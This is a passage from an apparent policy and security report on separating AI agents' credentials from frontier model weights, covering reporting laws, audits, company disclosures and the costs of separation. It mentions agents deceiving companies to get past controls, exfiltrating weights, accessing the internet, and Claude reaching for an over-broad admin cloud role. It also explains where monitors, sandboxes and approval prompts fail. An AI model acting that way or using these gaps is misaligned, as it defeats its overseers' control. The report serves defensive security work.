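| The agent deceives the company to get past its controls, and this materially raises catastrophic risk | Depends on what happens next | 15 days | 72 hours |
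| Someone uses the stolen model and a person dies | Five days for the theft | 15 days | 72 hours |

New York's short deadline therefore doesn't help when a theft has not yet hurt anyone, which is when a warning would be most useful. A court probably wouldn't call an agent's theft of a very valuable model a loss of property, because the company still has its own copy. A lawyer could still argue that the theft is itself a catastrophe under these laws, since they include losses of more than $1 billion and count intangible property.

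The European rule has a different weakness because the code defines exfiltration as access to weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model itself or an "unauthorised actor". If an agent copies another model's weights through a researcher's valid role, the company could claim that the access was authorized. Overly broad permissions would then make theft easier and give the company an excuse not to report it.

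### OpenAI's compliance document

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows what a company may publish to satisfy these rules. OpenAI wrote it as both its framework under California law and its public summary under the European code. The headings in the framework's table of security measures closely follow the code's.

The framework says that OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as multi-party approval and detailed logging. Only authorized personnel have access through interfaces, with rate limits and regular reviews. Models run in sandboxes that restrict outbound connections by default.

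The code covers authorizing both software and people, but OpenAI mentions only personnel, which it defines elsewhere in the table as employees and contractors. The document therefore doesn't explain how OpenAI decides which programs, including agents, may use the weights. It describes sandboxes and monitoring as protections against models acting as insiders, but doesn't address the credentials those models hold. It also doesn't name the attackers that OpenAI's security should stop, although the code requires signatories to define them. OpenAI may have done so in the full version for the AI Office.

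The document divides the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. In the highest tier, a model can gain resources "against active countermeasures". The security section doesn't link any of its measures to these tiers, so readers can't tell whether limits on access to weights get stricter as models become more capable of taking them.

### What the companies state

The table below compares companies on five questions about agents and weights. The ratings for Anthropic are based on its security reports, policy and engineering articles. Those for OpenAI are based on its framework and its posts about the July breach. "Not checked" implies nothing about a company's documents or practice.

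| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are internal agents' tokens limited and short-lived? | Partly stated: session tokens in its products, but no general rule for research agents | Partly stated: fewer standing privileges, but no token lifetimes | Not checked |
| Are weight-handling environments separate? | Partly stated: it separates networks by sensitivity | Partly stated: it isolates agents' environments and restricted one model's storage | Not checked |
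| Are interfaces to weights narrow? | Partly stated: it planned such research tools in 2024 | Partly stated: rate limits, but no list of permitted operations | Not checked |
| Do weight operations need two people? | Stated for access to weights | Partly stated: multi-party approval, but not for which operations | Not checked |
| Does any document say agents' credentials can't reach weights? | Not found | Not found | Not checked |

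Outsiders can look for the other five companies' answers in the frameworks that California's law requires. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon earn far more than the law's revenue threshold, and xAI's revenue is counted together with that of its affiliates. Any of the five that has trained a model above the computing threshold must therefore publish a framework that covers weight security.

### How much silence reveals

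A company that says nothing about agents' credentials may have no such control, or it may have one and keep it secret. How much an outsider can infer depends on how common secrecy is. Suppose that a share s of companies have the control, that a share a of those companies keep quiet about it, and that no company falsely claims to have it. The chance that a silent company has the control is then

sa / (sa + 1 − s).

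If half of all companies have the control and 90 percent of those don't disclose it, a company that doesn't mention the control still has a 47 percent chance of having it, barely below the initial estimate of 50 percent. If only 20 percent of the companies with the control didn't disclose it, the chance would fall to 17 percent. These numbers are invented, but the situation today is probably closer to the first case, because companies commonly withhold security details and OpenAI calls its list of measures "non-exhaustive".

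A company's statement that it has a control is more credible because California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But even a true statement shows only that the control exists, not that it works. Before it was hacked, Bybit could truthfully have said that at least three people approved each transfer from its cold wallet.

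The laws also give companies a reason to be vague. New York can fine a company up to $1 million the first time it breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million each time after that. A company could easily break a promise that no agent can read weights by accident, but OpenAI's statement that "access is tightly managed" is hard to disprove. Even for the smallest company covered, the fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so bad publicity may worry companies more.

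### Outside estimates of security levels

Few outside estimates exist to fill in some of what companies leave out. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, SL5 Task Force co-lead Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward a solid SL3. Thiergart thought a few of the most advanced might have been starting on parts of SL4, while some others seemed to be much lower.

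Thiergart didn't rate individual companies and noted that no such information was public. The estimate is a year and a half old, and OpenAI, for one, has rebuilt much of its research environment since then. The estimate is still relevant to agents because SL3 is the first of RAND's levels designed to stop insiders. If it was right, many companies had not fully reached that level when agents were beginning to take over more of their work.

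Thiergart also said in the talk that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's rules forbid from SL2 onward. Thiergart recalled that an engineer had left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. The documents were not weights, but the case suggests that even a company with a strong reputation for security can struggle to stop someone who has valid access.

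Thiergart proposed that governments reward companies for reaching SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. This would encourage better protection more directly than requiring companies to describe their protections, but someone would have to verify the level each company claimed.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Companies have a strong case for keeping numbers and names secret. A thief who knows the egress limit can send data slowly enough to stay below it. A thief who knows which supplier provides the approval software can attack the supplier, as happened in the Bybit theft. A thief who knows which employees can approve a copy could try to bribe or deceive them.

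The case for secrecy is weaker when a company would disclose only that no research agent's credential opens the weight store. This would help a thief only a little, because someone who had taken over an agent would know to look for another route. If most well-protected companies made this statement, thieves could also use the formula above to find the weaker ones. But skilled attackers can look for weak companies anyway, and pressure to make the same statement would give those companies a reason to improve.

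A published statement can also go out of date quickly. California and New York require companies to review their frameworks only once a year, but an administrator can change thousands of agents' permissions in a minute. A useful statement would therefore include the date of the last test and the environments tested.

### Confidential audits

An outside auditor can review the details without publishing them. Illinois will be the first US state to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Starting in 2028, the companies it covers must publish a framework that includes weight security and must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages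 risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the final text gives the auditor unredacted documents. To protect secrets, it lets the company require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The company pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. According to Levi and colleagues, the company must publish a redacted report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

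The technology industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Daily Herald reported. Lawmakers later clarified the auditors' qualifications and what an audit should include. The objection is reasonable for broad questions, such as whether a company manages catastrophic risk well, but much less convincing for credentials. An auditor can list the identities that agents use, compare them with the permissions on the weight store, and have an agent try to read a decoy checkpoint.

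Giving outsiders access to AI systems creates risks, including model theft and compromised credentials. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had support from Google, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) found that developers restrict outside evaluators' access because of security concerns, leaving the evaluators without information they need. They studied model testing, which can require access to the weights. An audit of agents' credentials needs only the access rules, the logs and a decoy, so the auditor never has to hold anything that opens the real weights. The access rules would still be valuable to a thief, so there is good reason to keep them on the company's premises.

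Europe relies more on its regulator. The AI Office receives unredacted reports, but the code calls for outside security reviews only if a company's own expertise is inadequate. The code's chairs urged that the office's AI safety unit grow to 100 people. Without enough specialists, the office could miss a rule that gives agents access to model weight storage, even if the company describes its access rules accurately.

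OpenAI's framework cites SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification, two common ways to check a company's general security. Companies largely choose which controls these checks cover, so an auditor may not examine whether an agent can read a model checkpoint.

The Illinois audit could have the same problem, because it mainly checks whether a company follows the law and its own framework. If the framework doesn't mention agents' credentials, the company could pass without anyone testing those credentials. New York's law lets the responsible state office require more reporting, so the office could ask each company for a yearly statement, confirmed by an outside auditor, on whether any agent could read model weights on the day of the test.

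## What separation costs in agents' work

A company can't truthfully state that no agent can read its weights until it has closed every route to them, which takes time and money. There are four kinds of cost:

- Engineers have to build separate environments and a weight interface, then move existing work over. The company pays for most of this once.
- Agents and staff lose time whenever a request needs approval, so this cost grows with the number of requests.
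- Agents do some tasks badly or not at all because they can't open the weights.
- Automatic checks use computing power, and the amount grows with the activity they cover.

Most of the published figures come from companies' wider efforts to contain agents, so at most part of each figure reflects how separating credentials from weights affects agents' work.

### OpenAI's delays came mostly from general containment

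In its August 18 post, OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Right after the Hugging Face breach, it stopped running its leading models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume.

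OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run and many Astra jobs were still on hold when it published the post. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

The last column of the table gives an estimate of whether a company would face the same cost if it only separated its weights.

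| Reported cost | What OpenAI was doing | Would separating weights cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause | Strengthening research environments and extending monitoring | Probably not |
| Jobs halted until migrated | Moving agents' code to stronger sandboxes and networks | Partly, because jobs that read checkpoints would also have to move |
| "Great cost and delays" | Raising security standards for research environments | Unclear, because OpenAI gives no breakdown |
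| Monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing monitored | Watching models for unauthorized actions | No |

Some of the delay may have come from the stronger weight protections that OpenAI had announced on August 7. OpenAI's second pause, from September 20 to October 1, came after an agent accessed the internet, not weights.

Separation could interrupt jobs, as happened when OpenAI stopped work before moving it because it no longer considered the old environments safe enough. A company that builds a weight-handling environment before an incident can keep each job running in the old environment until the new one is ready. It still has to pay for the engineering and run two systems for a while, but fewer researchers have to stop work.

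The monitoring figure means that if the monitored models run on 1,000 chips, the monitors need the equivalent of about 200 more. OpenAI says the extra computing power needed varies a lot between jobs. Monitoring needs this much because detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions.

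A permission check at a weight store needs almost no computing power. Protected hardware can slow software by anywhere from under 1 percent to more than a third, depending on the program. A company using these measures would still need general monitoring, since an agent with no access to weights can break into other systems.

### Sandboxes and permission prompts

The best measurements of how much interruptions hinder agents come from coding agents. Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before most actions. Anthropic then added a sandbox that limits which files the agent can change and which servers it can contact. In internal use, the sandbox reduced the number of permission prompts by 84 percent.

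A fixed limit on an agent's access can save time as well as improve security, because nobody has to approve actions within it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic favors such limits over relying on prompts or the model's own safeguards alone. Likewise, if nothing in an agent's environment can open the store of model weights, the company can let the agent run more commands without asking for approval.

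Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

Permission prompts take up users' time and provide little protection. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 percent of them. By August, the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one routine prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

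The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee guarding a valuable model. Still, the decline over a session should concern any company that plans to send its staff many weight requests. The same article reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. People may reject a plan because it is poor, but they clearly read plans more closely than prompts. A company would probably get better decisions if it asked staff to approve each experiment, with a full description, rather than each file.

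Auto mode replaces most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In an earlier Anthropic test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the check wrongly blocked about 40, or 0.4 percent. A wrongly blocked agent usually tries another approach, so the disruption is small.

Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. That probably overstates the effect of removing approval prompts, because Anthropic doesn't say it assigned customers to auto mode at random, and the most active users may have switched first. Prompts can also interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day, but most developers would rarely need approval to use weights.

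An automated check is too weak to be the only protection for weights. The March version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It also let the agent's built-in tools read files without a check because reading doesn't change anything, but for weights, reading the file is itself the harmful step.

The check has stopped at least one action that could have exposed weights. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. If the checkpoint store had been in the same cloud account, that role could have given Claude access to it.

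People also avoid controls that slow them down. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Researchers who have to wait for approval to use each checkpoint may similarly get one approval, copy the checkpoint to a research folder and let all their agents use the copy. A slow approval process can therefore make the weights less secure.

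### RAND on restricting ordinary research

RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI models, helps to show why protecting weights should disrupt research less than protecting knowledge. Its five levels of protection correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights, but the restrictions cover much more of a researcher's day:

| Level | Effect on ordinary research |
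|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Minimal burden, mostly standard security practice |
| 3 | Noticeable constraints, such as no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Access to the most sensitive insights needs at least two people, and AI coding assistants must run locally |
| 5 | No remote work on insights, and nobody works across the most sensitive compartments |

At level 5, RAND allows no exceptions to strict operating rules, even when systems are down.

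Rules like these would limit agents severely. At level 4, a research team would lose any coding agent that another company runs on its own servers. Even a locally run agent would be less useful if it could read only one compartment, because it couldn't find out that another team had already solved the same problem. An agent blocked only from the weights can still search all the code, documents and experiment logs.

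RAND expects security at levels 4 and 5 to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights, because insights are harder to contain. It thinks a company could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. Most research could then continue much as before, with strict rules for the people and programs that handle the weight files.

RAND warns that some level 4 measures, including changes to buildings and staff vetting, take a long time to put in place. A company that expects to need them has to start spending money on them long before they protect anything.

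These conclusions rest on expert judgment, not on measurements of lost working time. RAND consulted 20 experts through a workshop and worksheets and interviewed eight. Of the 20, only one had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the study contains little direct evidence from the researchers whose work would be affected.

The experts disagreed strongly about measures that would reduce productivity. Those who stressed security and those who stressed productivity generally agreed that the security was needed and that the loss of productivity would be large, but they disagreed on whether the benefits justified that loss for a particular organization. RAND's earlier experts had disagreed in a similar way about how many people should have access to weights.

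### An illustrative day with 1,000 tasks

Suppose that a company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks in a day and that 30 of them touch weights. Each of the 30 needs approval, which makes the agent wait 30 minutes and takes 10 minutes of staff time in total. The cost for the day is

30 × 30 minutes = 15 agent-hours of waiting

30 × 10 minutes = 5 hours of staff time.

If a narrow interface can handle 24 of the tasks without individual approval, only six requests remain, and the total time falls to 3 agent-hours of waiting and 1 hour of staff work. The average wait across all 1,000 tasks drops from 54 seconds to about 11.

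The staff time matters more than the agents' waiting time, because a waiting agent uses little computing power and the company can start another agent in the meantime. But the wait is only 30 minutes if someone is available to approve the request. If 10 of the 30 requests arrive at night and wait eight hours, the total wait rises from 15 to 90 agent-hours. Researchers can avoid some of these delays by requesting approval for overnight work before they go home.

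The interface also has to save enough staff time to justify building it. If four engineers spent three months on it, that would take about 1,900 hours. At the example's saving of 4 staff hours a day, the company would need about 475 working days to recover that time. With 30,000 tasks a day and the same proportions, the interface would save 120 staff hours a day, and the company would recover the time in about 16 working days. Maintenance would lengthen both periods.

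A small company might therefore find it cheaper to approve each request by hand. A company with tens of thousands of agents has little choice but to use the interface. Without it, 30,000 tasks would produce 900 requests a day and take 150 hours of staff time, the full working day of about 19 people. Those staff would soon be approving requests without reading them.

### Teams that use weights all day

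A company-wide average can hide a heavy burden on a few teams. The next table uses the same waiting and staff times but varies how many tasks touch weights and how many the interface can handle. All the numbers are invented.

| Group, with 1,000 tasks a day | Touch weights | Handled by interface | Agent-hours waiting | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 30 | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| Training team | 300 | 240 | 30 | 10 |
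| Interpretability team | 600 | 120 | 240 | 80 |

The training team uses weights often, but many of its tasks are standard. Its agents start training runs, restart failed ones and test new checkpoints, and fixed operations can cover all of these tasks. Separation would be a much greater burden for a team that invents new training methods.

Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, can rely much less on fixed operations. In the example, approving their agents' requests takes 80 staff hours a day, or ten full-time staff, which no company would accept for long.

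The team could instead request one approval per project. Suppose the 480 remaining tasks belong to 12 projects. If each approval covers a named checkpoint for one day, the staff time falls from 80 hours to 2. Approvers could spend half an hour on each request and still need only 6 hours.

Because one mistaken approval now covers about 40 tasks, the agents' code should run inside the weight-handling environment, with a limit on how much data can leave. An approval then lets the agents analyze the model but not take a copy out.

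No company appears to have published the share of agent tasks that need access to model weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on agents, prompts and monitoring, but those figures don't show this share. A company could estimate it by comparing its weight store's logs with its list of agent tasks, team by team.

Logs from before separation would overstate how often agents need the weights, because agents with broad access may open a checkpoint when a test score would be enough. After separation, researchers stop assigning tasks that they expect to be blocked, so the logs would understate the need. The company could correct for this by recording refused requests and asking researchers which tasks they had dropped.

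### Safety research and competition

Critics of strict separation have a good argument that it could hinder safety research. Researchers who look for deception or hidden goals in a model may need to examine its activations or change its weights, and their agents are more useful when they can try many analyses quickly. If a rule meant to improve safety slows this work with approvals while other teams keep making the model more capable, the company could end up with a poorer understanding of its models.

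OpenAI partly addressed this problem in August by moving safety and alignment work to its new environments first. This shortened the delay for those researchers, although OpenAI hasn't published how long they waited.

Delays also matter in competition with other companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. He also expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

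The competitive argument is stronger against a two-week pause than against keeping agents' credentials away from weights, because a pause also stops work that doesn't involve weights, while separation mainly slows the tasks that need them. Most agent tasks probably don't need weights. An agent can fix a bug, write a test, search a codebase or analyze a log without opening a checkpoint.

That doesn't help an interpretability team whose agents need weights for most of their work. The company can reduce that team's burden by designing its first custom interface operations for them, such as returning selected activations or measuring the effect of a small change to the model. In the example, raising the share of the team's weight tasks that the interface handles from 20 to 60 percent would save 120 agent-hours and 40 staff hours a day. That is ten times what the interface saves in the company-wide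 example, for the same number of agent tasks.
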